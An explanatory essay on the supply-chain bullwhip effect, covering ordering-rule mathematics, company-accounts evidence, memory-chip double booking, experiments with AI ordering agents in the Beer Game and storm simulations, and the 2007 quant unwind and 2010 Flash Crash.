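The last cause is rationing. When a product is short, suppliers often divide what they have in proportion to customers' orders, which rewards customers for ordering more than they need. Suppose two chains each need 100 cartons and the dairy has 150. If both order honestly, each gets 75. If one orders 200, it gets 100 and the honest chain gets 50. If both order 200, each gets 75 again, but the dairy now has orders for 400 cartons when the chains need only 200. Buyers are restrained by the risk that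 the dairy finds more milk than expected and delivers everything they ordered. Lee and colleagues proved that rational buyers in this position still order more than they would if supply were unlimited. Their reasoning also covers shortages that buyers only fear.

These causes can add to one another. A retailer that sees a surge in demand raises its forecast, guesses that other retailers have seen the same surge, and orders a little extra in case the supplier runs short.

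Lee and colleagues also interpreted the Beer Game differently. They accepted that players neglect goods on order, but pointed out that someone who doesn't know the pattern of demand is right to treat a jump in orders as information about future demand. Croson and Donohue tested this in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006) by telling every player how demand was distributed and removing the usual operational causes. Orders still grew more variable upstream, so human error seems to be enough to produce the effect in the laboratory. Lee and colleagues proved that the effect can also occur without it.

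A well-designed ordering program would not necessarily cure the bullwhip effect, because human error is not its only cause. The effect also arises when rational buyers revise forecasts, fill trucks, chase discounts and pad orders in a shortage to lower their own firm's costs. The same actions can lower those costs when a program places the orders, and a program designed to minimize them may act this way more consistently than a person would.

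### How much a standard ordering rule amplifies demand

In a companion chapter to their 2000 journal article, Chen and colleagues calculated the size of the effect for a retailer that uses one of the simplest forecasts, an average of the last *p* periods' sales. The retailer follows an order-up-to policy with a lead time of *L*, so an order placed at the end of day *t* arrives at the start of day *t + L*. With *L* = 2, an order sent on Monday night arrives on Wednesday morning.

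In the simplest version, the target is *L* times the forecast. Each new day's sales enter the average and the oldest day's sales drop out, so the forecast changes by the difference between them divided by *p*. The target changes by *L* times as much, and the retailer adds that change to the replacement of what it has just sold:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest sales − (L/p) × sales p days earlier

If sales on different days are independent, the two terms vary independently, and their variances add up to

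variance of orders ÷ variance of demand = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

If a retailer also holds safety stock and revises it as its forecast errors change, the formula gives a lower bound on how much its orders vary.

If *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, a store that normally sells 100 cartons of milk a day but sells 110 one day will order 114 that night. Ten of the extra cartons replace the extra sales, and four raise its stock to the new, higher target. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the store orders 96. It has ordered the right amount of milk overall, but its supplier has seen orders rise 14 above normal and later fall four below. Under the formula, the variance of the store's orders is 2.12 times that of its sales.

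The wholesaler sees only the store's orders and applies the same rule to them. The distributor and the dairy do the same with the orders they receive. The minimum ratio therefore grows by a factor of 2.12 at each stage and reaches about 20 when the dairy orders from its farms. The table compares this with a chain in which every stage knows what shoppers bought.

| Orders placed by | Peak order, sales data not shared | Variance ratio, not shared (at least) | Peak order, sales data shared | Variance ratio, shared |
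|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 114 | 2.12 | 114 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 120 | 4.49 | 118 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 127 | 9.53 | 122 | 6.28 |
| Dairy | 138 | 20.2 | 126 | 9.32 |

Without shared data, the dairy's true ratio is higher than 20. It is about 38 when the rule is applied exactly at all four stages, because the dip after each jump affects the next stage's forecast. Five days after the busy day, the wholesaler's average drops a high order and adds a low one, so its target falls for both reasons.

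Shared sales data stops each firm from mistaking its customer's restocking for new demand. Of the 14 extra cartons the store orders, ten replace what shoppers bought and four raise the store's own stock. A wholesaler that sees only the order treats all 14 as demand and forecasts from them, while one that also sees the till data forecasts from the ten. The second wholesaler still has to supply all 14, and it needs another four to raise its own stock, so its order goes up by 18. With shared data, each stage adds to the increase in orders instead of multiplying it.

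Sharing sales data cannot remove the effect, for the same reason. Every firm knows what shoppers are buying but still raises its target when sales rise, and the dairy's orders include all four adjustments. In the formula, the dairy's *L* becomes the chain's total lead time of eight days. Chen and colleagues found that amplification remains even when all stages use the same data, forecasts and ordering rules.

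If the store averages 20 days of sales instead of five, the ratio falls to 1.22 per stage, and the minimum over four stages falls to about 2.2. However, the store then responds more slowly when demand really does change. A retailer that never updates its target doesn't amplify changes in demand at all, and in Sterman's simulations of the Beer Game, the lowest-cost rule also never updated its forecast.

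More elaborate forecasts can make orders vary more. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales the most weight, amplifies changes in demand more than a plain average of equal accuracy. For the store above, the ratio would be 2.87 instead of 2.12. Adding a trend to the forecast makes orders more variable still, even if sales have no trend, because the program must estimate one more quantity from noisy data. Firms normally judge a forecast by its error, but two forecasts with the same error can lead to quite different orders upstream.

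Serving many stores does not help the dairy either. Chen and colleagues derived the same minimum ratio of the variance of total orders to the variance of total sales for any number of retailers that use this rule with the same settings. Total sales across many stores vary less in proportion to their size, but the ordering rule still amplifies the variation that remains.

The model has two weak points. It assumes the store can return surplus stock free of charge, because the formula sometimes produces a negative order, though Chen and colleagues report that simulations without this assumption gave similar results. The more serious weakness is that a retailer with steady, independent daily sales doesn't need a moving average. If it knew that demand was stable, it would fix its target and the amplification would vanish. Real retailers don't know this, and Lee and colleagues show that amplification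 also occurs when sales are linked from one period to the next and updating the target is the best policy, so the effect doesn't depend on a needless forecast.

### What company accounts show

Real supply chains amplify changes in demand less than these examples suggest. Companies rarely publish their orders, so researchers estimate them from company accounts by adding the change in a firm's inventory to its sales. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) did this for whole US industries. It found that wholesale industries amplified changes in demand, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

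Cachon and colleagues found amplification in 61 of 75 industries after removing seasonal patterns, but in only 39 with the patterns left in. Seasonal demand can hide amplification because producers can plan for it. A toy factory that knows Christmas is coming can spread its production over the autumn, so its output varies less than its sales.

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied individual companies instead, using quarterly accounts from more than 4,000 listed US firms from 1974 to 2008. About 65 percent of the firms amplified changes in demand. The variance of a firm's orders was on average 15.8 percent higher than that of its sales, with a median of 6.7 percent. The average was 2.4 percent for food stores, 18.3 percent for food manufacturers and 28.9 percent for makers of electronic equipment. For the milk chain, this suggests that a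 supermarket's own ordering adds little and that most of the growth happens further upstream.

The two studies disagree partly because of how they group the data. When Bray and Mendelson combined their firms into narrow industries, the average effect fell from 15.8 percent to 5.5 percent. It fell to 1.2 percent in broader groups and disappeared in the broadest, at −1.7 percent. Combining firms tends to cancel out their individual surprises but leaves the seasonal swings, which reach every firm at the same time and which firms usually smooth.

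Company figures better describe the position of a supplier with one big customer, because it has to cope with that customer's swings. Industry figures are more relevant to a supplier that serves a whole industry, since it faces only what remains after its customers' swings partly cancel out, which in these data was very little on average. That is reassuring about systemic risk only as long as firms overreact at different times. If their forecasts began to rise and fall together, for example because they used the same model, more of the amplification would remain in the industry total.

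Other evidence points to a larger effect between pairs of firms. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data*, a 2016 study, used companies' disclosures about their major customers to link 5,494 US buyers and suppliers between 1976 and 2009, and estimated that variability increases by an average of 90 percent from buyer to supplier. The disclosures cover only major customers, though the estimate includes a correction for that selection. Case studies of pasta, soup and toys also found amplification, but Bray and Mendelson warn that researchers are more likely to write up a company that has the problem.

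Amplification also varies greatly between firms, and about a third of the companies in Bray and Mendelson's sample did not amplify changes in demand at all. The problem may be shrinking, since the average effect fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008, as information technology became much cheaper. Better ordering software could be one reason, but comparing two periods can't separate its effect from that of other changes.

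None of these studies covers the AI forecasting of the 2020s. Quarterly accounts from normal years also provide little evidence about a severe shortage, when buyers have the strongest motive to inflate their orders.

### Duplicate orders in chip shortages

A buyer who fears a shortage can also place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras once one of them delivers. This is likely to happen with computer memory, because chips from different makers are often interchangeable and new factories take years to build. Lee and colleagues noted in 1997 that the market for DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and phones, had a reputation for swinging much more than the computer market.

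During the chip shortage of 2020–22, memory buyers ordered more than they needed and built up stockpiles, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). When their own sales weakened, they used up the stockpiles and stopped reordering. Memory sales had fallen by almost a third by the end of 2022, prices collapsed, and Samsung and then SK Hynix cut production. The sequence resembles the second half of a Beer Game, but some of the fall came from weaker demand for the finished products, and the account doesn't separate this from the effect of buyers using up their stockpiles.

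By late 2025 memory chips were scarce again. DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024 but only two to four weeks by October 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This time the shortage began with real demand from the construction of AI data centers. Memory makers gave data center customers priority, and an executive at one supplier said other buyers were becoming "a bit panicked", according to KrASIA's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*.

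Several signs suggest that buyers have been inflating their orders. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), citing unnamed sources in Nikkei Asia, reported that in January 2026 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest memory makers, were asking customers to name their end customers and order volumes to prevent overbooking. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, said that "double booking" had increased in every severe memory shortage he had seen, according to Thairath Online. He compared it to travelers who find one airline full and book with another, so that total bookings overstate how many people want to fly. In July, Han's *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* (2026) described DRAM lead times growing longer even though demand for finished products was uneven.

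This evidence shows that suppliers suspect duplicate orders and that buyers have a motive to place them, but nobody has published a count. Samsung said early in 2026 that it could fill only 70 percent of its DRAM orders, according to PC Gamer. In April it reported that the share had fallen to a record low as customers rushed to secure future supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* (2026). But a maker that ships 70 chips against orders for 100 can't tell from those numbers whether its customers need 100 chips or 80. To find out, someone would have to match orders across all the makers by end customer. Large cancellations once supply improves would also be strong evidence of duplicate orders, but they hadn't happened by November.

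The reports also describe decisions by buyers and executives, and none identifies ordering software as a cause. But software could reproduce the pattern without any intent to deceive. If a group of buyers needs 100 chips a week and the makers can supply only 70, the buyers' programs record that 70 percent of an order arrives, so they order 143 to get 100. The makers still have only 70 chips, which now fill 49 percent of the orders, and the programs raise the next order to 204. This is a feedback loop, in which a program's output changes the data it acts on next. Apparent demand has doubled in two rounds, even though each program measured the fill rate correctly.

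Chipmakers respond by distrusting orders. New capacity takes at least two years to build, and makers worry it could sit idle if the surge passes, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Samsung told investors that it would "minimize the risk of oversupply". Lee and colleagues had warned that orders placed in a shortage can be uninformative or even misleading, and a maker that gives them less weight will build less, so honest buyers also wait longer. The head of the Taiwanese memory firm Team Group expects supply and demand to stay out of balance until at least late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). But Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, sees a risk of future overcapacity, and until makers know how many of their orders are duplicates, they can't rule out either a long shortage or a glut.

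## What happens when AI agents place the orders

Sterman's Beer Game players were people, but researchers have since had AI agents place the orders in the Beer Game and similar simulated supply chains. The agents often run a chain at lower cost than people do, but the same agents can produce very different results in two games with identical customer demand.

### Agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had a language model play each of the four roles in the Beer Game. Each week, an agent reads a short text listing its stock, its unfilled orders, its customer's latest order and the last order it placed, then replies with the number of cases to order. The costs and customer demand are the same as in the board game. Long and colleagues compared the agents' games with those played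 by more than 100 students at Georgia Tech.

In games of 20 weeks, the student teams spent $3,207 on average. The best agents spent $652, about 80 percent less. They ran on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with a limit on their spending and a weekly report of what customers had bought. (The text calls the model Qwen-3 4B and the detailed results call it Qwen2.5 3B, so it is unclear which one achieved this.)

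A few bad teams raised the students' average cost, which makes it an easy benchmark to beat. The eleven teams' costs ranged from $696 to $8,785, and Long and colleagues had already excluded another team with costs of $208,920. The median team's costs were $1,735. The best agents still beat that by 62 percent, but agents running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, did worse than the median team, averaging $2,142 without any help.

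The choice of model mattered most. When GPT-4o mini placed the orders, costs were more than twice as high as the students' costs. Replacing it with the newer GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 percent.

### Identical games with different results

Long and colleagues then had each of three models play the same 25-week game 30 times, without changing the customers, instructions or rules.

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
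|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

The runs differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same text can lead to different orders. Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences, both upstream and over time, "agent bullwhip". Whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game, agent bullwhip concerns how much its order for a given week varies between runs of the same game. In week 15 of the Qwen games, the retailer's orders hardly differed from run to run, while those further upstream differed widely. The differences also grew over time, because an unusual order changes the stock and deliveries on which the agent bases later orders.

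To separate this from the ordinary effect, they split the variance of a firm's orders into two parts:

variance of orders = variance due to demand + variance due to the agent's inconsistency

To measure the demand part, a researcher would run each pattern of customer demand many times, average the agent's orders for each pattern, and measure how much those averages differ. To measure the inconsistency part, the researcher would hold the pattern fixed and measure how much the orders differ between runs. Long and colleagues isolated the inconsistency by having customers buy exactly four cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, and they varied more further up the supply chain.

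A simplified model shows why. Suppose each firm follows an order-up-to policy, but its target contains a random error with variance σ² every week. An error that raises this week's order by one case lowers next week's by one case, so it adds 2σ² to the variance of orders. The next firm upstream treats the extra case as demand and amplifies it by a factor of at least Γ:

variance due to inconsistency at stage k ≥ 2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

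Γ depends on how many weeks of demand the target covers and how strongly the forecast reacts to the latest order. If the target covers three weeks and the forecast gives the latest order a weight of 20 percent, Γ is 2.6. An error with a standard deviation of one case then makes the retailer's orders vary by 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least about 7.5. A smoother forecast brings Γ closer to 1, which nearly removes the ordinary bullwhip effect, but each firm still adds its own errors to those it receives.

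*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found the same instability in a different game with newer models. Four companies trade for 12 periods, and customers want about 12 units per period. Customers don't wait for goods that are out of stock, and companies can't spend more cash than they have. Three small models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) each played the game under three patterns of demand, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant.

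When Amar repeated GPT-6 Luna's games with the fire, using the same demand, the variance of the supplier's orders in one game rose from 8 to 134 times that of customer demand. The fire seemed to make no difference to the factory's orders in the first round, but in the second it seemed to make them almost six times as variable. Because results varied this much between rounds and the pilot used only three patterns of demand, it supports few claims about particular models. In both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna, the models Amar reran, amplified demand at every stage, and DeepSeek amplified it more than a standard order-up-to policy did.

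Unanswered requests caused some of the first round's swings. DeepSeek and Luna failed to answer 30 of the 576 requests sent to them, because of usage limits or because DeepSeek's reasoning ran past the maximum length, and the game recorded each missing answer as an order for zero units. Amar corrected for this, but a real shop whose agent runs on a rented model could order nothing for a day if the model doesn't answer and nobody has set up a fallback.

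### How the agents misorder

In Amar's game, the variance of the AI retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the AI supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times. The order-up-to policy, a textbook rule, also amplified demand, by 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier. The agents often did worse than this rule, but not always. In games without a fire, GPT-6 Luna amplified demand 13 times as the supplier, compared with 41 times for the rule.

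Much of the agents' amplification came from ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Real stores may order this way to fill their trucks, but Amar's game has no fixed cost per order. Customers still got at least 94 percent of what they wanted in every game, so they would have noticed little, but the chain as a whole usually earned less than it did under the scripted rules.

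A warning of trouble can make every company overorder at once. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulates a four-company supply chain whose importer receives goods through a port that a typhoon may close. On day 11, all four companies read that the port has a 50 percent chance of closing. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent, and any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer can build up stock only by ordering on day 11 or 12. A closure cuts off about 12 units of supply, so the expected loss at the first warning is about six units.

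Joo and colleagues first tested plain formulas, without AI agents, on 1,000 patterns of demand. The best response to the warning was for the importer alone to raise its stock target by half the expected loss, which lowered the chain's average cost by about 1 percent. When every company raised its target by the full expected loss, the chain's costs rose by about 10 percent, because the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock just before the port could close.

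They then gave the orders to four recent models, each of which ran all four companies through the same ten patterns of demand.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather, compared with the plain order-up-to policy | Extra units ordered when the storm seems to be approaching | Average change in cost due to the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to policy, importer adds the expected loss | same | 14.0 | −2.0 |
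| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The losses for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warnings on all ten patterns. Sonnet's chain lost far more to the warnings than a chain following the plain order-up-to policy loses to the typhoon. The loss from the typhoon under that policy averages 57.7 over the 1,000 patterns and only 27.6 over these ten.

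Opus ordered more extra stock than Sonnet but lost less, so the amount of extra stock doesn't explain Sonnet's larger loss. Sonnet's agents ordered late and kept ordering while the port was closed. Its wholesaler used up the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled. Like the people Sterman studied, Sonnet's agents also gave too little weight to goods already on order. They took account of at most 27 percent of those goods, compared with 34 percent for Sterman's players and 47 to 90 percent for the other three models.

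Telling agents to cooperate doesn't guarantee a better result. In *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025), a manufacturer's agent orders on behalf of a retailer, an arrangement that many real companies use. Two versions without cooperation, run 30 times in each of four disruptions, met only about 11 percent of customer demand in most cases. The early cooperative versions often met less than 5 percent. The manufacturer collected all the stock in its own warehouse, and the retailer, which no longer placed orders, ran out.

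This is weak evidence about AI agents. The retailer ran short because Dhar's program had no rule for sending stock on to it, and once Dhar added one, the chain met all demand. The main experiment also used ordinary code in place of the language model's text generation. The baseline turned away almost nine customers in ten, which reflects its settings more than ordering policies in general. More broadly, a gap in the arrangement between two firms can lead to a bad outcome even when both make sensible decisions.

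### Votes, budget caps and training

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but results still varied widely between runs. They conclude that the model's ordering policy overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods already on the way, so more answers mostly repeat the same mistakes.

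That explains the high costs better than the differences between runs, since an agent that made the same mistake every time would play 30 identical games. The runs may differ because, in the paper's mathematical model, voting reduces the random error but the supply chain amplifies whatever is left. Suppose an agent answers "nothing" 48 percent of the time and "30 cases" 52 percent of the time. A vote over 100 answers will still come out as "nothing" in about a third of the runs.

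Budget caps worked better. Long and colleagues limited each agent's total spending, which stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing an enormous order. In the 20-week games, the cap cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, though Llama's results still varied by 37 percent of their average, down from 46. In the 25-week games, it cut Qwen's average cost by 22 percent and the cost of its worst run by 45 percent, and reduced the variation from 26 to 12 percent. But the right cap is hard to choose. In the 25-week games it was twice total customer demand, which a real firm would not know in advance. A cap that is too tight would also block the large orders needed when demand really does surge.

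Further training brought the largest gains. Qwen-3 4B played batches of games with random demand and was trained to favor the decisions that led to lower costs. One model learned from playing all four companies, and separate copies of it then played the standard game, each seeing only its own company's situation. The average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, the cost of the worst run from $2,847 to $1,353, and the variation from 26 to 13 percent.

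But when Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, which is closer to what independent firms would do, the supply chain performed worse than with no training, and extreme orders persisted. The successful version also scored each decision by the costs of the company that made it, but it trained one model for all four companies, so the benefit seems to have come from pooling their experience. To copy that, competing supermarkets and their suppliers would have to share cost data, and they would then all depend on the same model.

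Another option is to keep the language model out of the daily orders. In *SabreAgent* (2026), a language model helps design the ordering policy beforehand, and statistical forecasts and conventional optimization then place the orders. Most of the published methods it is compared with consult a language model every period. *SabreAgent*'s policy always gives the same order for the same data, which removes the random error that Long and colleagues describe, but a mistake in the design would still recur in every order.

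### Better averages and bad runs

On an optimistic reading, better models damp the swings in demand that weak models amplify. The typhoon study is the best evidence for this. In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every stage, while a formula fitted to Sterman's human players made the factory's orders 3.8 times as variable as demand. The four models are also much newer than GPT-5 mini. However, the agents kept their orders steady partly by holding more stock. Joo and colleagues also sampled each decision only once, so their results don't measure how much identical runs would differ.

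In the results of Long and colleagues, a better average did not always bring a narrower spread. In the 20-week games, GPT-4o mini cost an average of $7,093 with a variation of 13 percent, and the newer Llama 4 Maverick cost an average of $2,080 with a variation of 46 percent. Both had a standard deviation of a little over $900, so a firm that looked only at the averages would have missed the risk that the cheaper model was no more predictable in dollars. Qwen-3 4B did better, since even its worst 25-week run cost less than GPT-5 mini's average one, and training improved both its average and its spread. I think the optimists are probably right about ordinary weeks, and that the spread can shrink too if developers work on it directly.

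Thirty runs are too few to establish how bad the worst case could be. If a disaster happens in 1 percent of runs, about three quarters of 30-run sets would contain none. But a retailer whose agents manage 1,000 products runs the equivalent of about 2,000 half-year games every year, and could expect around 20 such disasters in that time.

Systemic risk also depends on whether the errors coincide. Suppose 100 chains buy from one supplier, and each chain's orders have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cases. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the supplier's total has a standard deviation of 100 cases. If all the chains err in the same direction at the same time, the standard deviation is 1,000. Agent bullwhip arises from random differences between runs, so it mainly endangers the chain in which it occurs. The response to a typhoon warning is more worrying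 because the models' errors would not offset each other. After reading the same text, three of the four models, from two competing developers, ordered too much, and the fourth ordered about as much as the formula.

### Evidence from real businesses

There seems to be no documented case of interacting AI ordering systems causing a wide disruption. A brief search of news and research up to early December 2026 found only mishaps at single businesses, though it did not cover AI incident databases.

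The clearest cases come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses. Its agent in San Francisco ordered too many candles for a shop (Accounting Today, *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*). At its café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona bought 6,000 napkins and placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*). Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). In an earlier experiment with a vending machine, Anthropic gave its agent written instructions not to order far more than its storage could hold. Such an instruction is only a request, so it is weaker than a budget cap that blocks the order.

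A café that places ten orders in two days is a nuisance to its napkin supplier. If several hundred cafés did the same, they could create a false surge in demand, but nobody has yet reported one.

Older machine-learning systems have been placing orders for longer, with fewer signs of trouble. By 2017 the British supermarket chain Morrisons was using machine learning to order 26,000 products for 491 stores, according to Chain Store Age's *Supermarket chain taps AI to improve automated replenishment* (2017). Morrisons credited the system with 30 percent fewer empty shelves, Food Dive reported. *Mitigating bullwhip effect in supply chains* examined 2,159 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2016 to 2020 and found a smaller bullwhip effect in firms that had digitized more. The benefit was weaker for firms that depended on a few large customers. The study covers digital technology in general, so it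 doesn't isolate the effect of AI ordering.

People may have prevented some problems by changing the orders that automated systems recommend. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* compared a conventional system's advice with the orders that five supermarkets placed, and found that store managers consistently changed the recommended orders. Because these changes vary from store to store, every store is less likely to repeat the same error. An agent that sends its orders straight to the supplier removes that check.

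The lack of a known disaster is only mildly reassuring, because few companies let agents order unsupervised and a disaster caused by agents would be hard to recognize. A supplier sees the size of an order but not whether a person, a formula or an agent chose it. Most of Sterman's players wrongly blamed their customers, and a dairy that receives a strange run of orders from several chains could easily make the same mistake.

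## What algorithmic trading failures show about interacting software

Financial regulators can trace a strange order more easily than a dairy can, because an exchange records which account made each trade and when. Some of the best-documented failures of automated decision-making therefore come from finance. Three of them, from 2007, 2010 and 2012, happened in different ways, and only the first two depended on interaction between firms. The programs involved were statistical models for picking shares, a fixed rule for selling futures and a router that passed on customers' orders, none of which was modern AI.

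### August 2007: similar funds that sold together

Quantitative hedge funds choose investments with statistical models. A typical fund buys shares that its model rates as cheap and bets against those it rates as expensive. It bets against a share by borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. When the whole market falls, gains on these bets offset losses on the shares the fund owns, so the fund looks safe enough to run on a large amount of borrowed money.

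From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, quote press reports that a fund run by Highbridge Capital Management was down 18 percent for the month by 8 August, and that one run by Goldman Sachs lost more than 30 percent in a week.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed the "unwind hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a bank's trading desk or a fund with many kinds of investment had to raise cash or reduce its risk quickly, perhaps because lenders demanded more collateral. It sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had bet against. Other funds with similar models held much the same positions, so they lost money both on the shares they owned, which fell, and on the shares they had bet against, which rose. These losses left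 them with too much debt for their capital, so they had to sell as well, which moved prices further against all of them.

Borrowing makes this loop strong. To use invented numbers, suppose a fund owns 100 million dollars of shares, bought with 20 million of its investors' money and 80 million of loans, and has to keep its holdings at five times its investors' money. If the shares fall by 1 percent, the holdings are worth 99 million and the investors' money has shrunk to 19 million. Five times 19 is 95, so the fund must sell 4 million dollars of shares. For a fund that keeps its holdings at *L* times its investors' money:

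share of holdings to sell ≈ (L − 1) × fall in price

Now suppose that many funds own these shares, and that the price drops by 0.2 percent whenever the whole group sells 1 percent of its holdings. After the 1 percent fall, the group sells 4 percent, which lowers the price by another 0.8 percent. That forces further sales and a further fall of 0.64 percent, and so on. The falls add up to roughly

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − k), where k = price impact × (L − 1)

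Here *k* is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, so a 1 percent fall grows to about 5 percent, and the investors lose more than a fifth of their money. If the funds kept their holdings at three times their investors' money, the total fall would be 1.7 percent. At six times, *k* reaches 1, and the selling continues until buyers from outside the group step in.

A fund knows how much it has borrowed, but it can't work out the price impact from its own books, because the impact depends on how many other funds hold the same shares. If the group were a fifth as large, the same first fall would grow to only about 1.2 percent, but each fund's balance sheet would look the same. Khandani and Lo quote Rothman, an analyst who studied the episode that month, as concluding that the industry's risk models had understated the danger because they were not calibrated for quantitative funds "creating our own contagion". In effect,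 the models treated market conditions as fixed when the funds' own trades were changing them.

Khandani and Lo could not test this directly because hedge funds and their lenders keep their positions secret. For the 2008 paper, they built stand-in portfolios from five well-known formulas for picking shares, such as buying companies whose accounting value is high compared with their share price. They used about 805 million trades in large, medium and small US companies to see when such portfolios would have lost money. Portfolios built on the three formulas for finding cheap shares declined steadily through July. Forced selling appears to have come in a short burst on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of the market until 1 p.m.

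Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market maker, a trader who buys what others are selling and resells it soon afterwards. This strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it. They infer that real market makers began to withdraw their capital on 8 August. With fewer market makers buying, each forced sale would have moved prices more, which means a larger *k* in the formula above.

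On 10 August the funds' strategies recovered much of what they had lost, though a fund that had sold two days earlier missed the recovery. The rebound suggests that forced selling had moved the prices, since it would be harder to explain if the models had simply picked bad companies.

The explanation fits the data well, but Khandani and Lo call it "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". They also withdrew the claim in their 2007 paper that some people in the industry knew what had happened. By 2008 they thought that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation they were trading in.

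### 6 May 2010: a selling rule and a crowd of fast traders

The Flash Crash lasted little more than half an hour, and regulators could examine every trade in the market where it began. That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only electronically, on a Chicago exchange. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly wrote the official report. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of more than 15,000 trading accounts.

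In *Crash Cart*, the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalled that traders were nervous all day about economic news from Europe, and that by the afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. A mutual fund company then set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect its shares against a further fall. This was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, but it equaled only about 3 percent of the average daily trading volume in E-mini contracts earlier that week.

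| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The company's program starts selling |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price stops falling |
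| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The futures price is nearly back where it started |

The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took. This rule is sensible on most days, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But on 6 May, much of the trading came from fast traders who were reselling the same contracts to one another.

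Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts, which they call High Frequency Traders, that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. In the three days before the crash, these accounts did about a third of all E-mini trading. Their combined net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or on the days before, which was far too few to absorb the 75,000-contract sell order. They bought from the selling program and soon resold, often to each other. Each resale added to the trading volume, and because the program sold 9 percent of that volume, it sold more as they traded.

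This is a feedback loop, and a small model shows how it could grow. Suppose unrelated trading comes to *B* contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *n* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. The program's sales per minute, *S*, then settle where

S = 0.09 × (B + nS), which gives S = 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09n)

If *B* is 20,000, the program sells about 2,000 contracts a minute when nobody resells them, 3,300 when each one changes hands five times, and 18,000 when each one changes hands ten times. At twelve times, sales keep growing without limit. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or some 2,600 a minute, so it was probably far from that point. But the rule still made the program sell faster as trading sped up, while buyers were disappearing.

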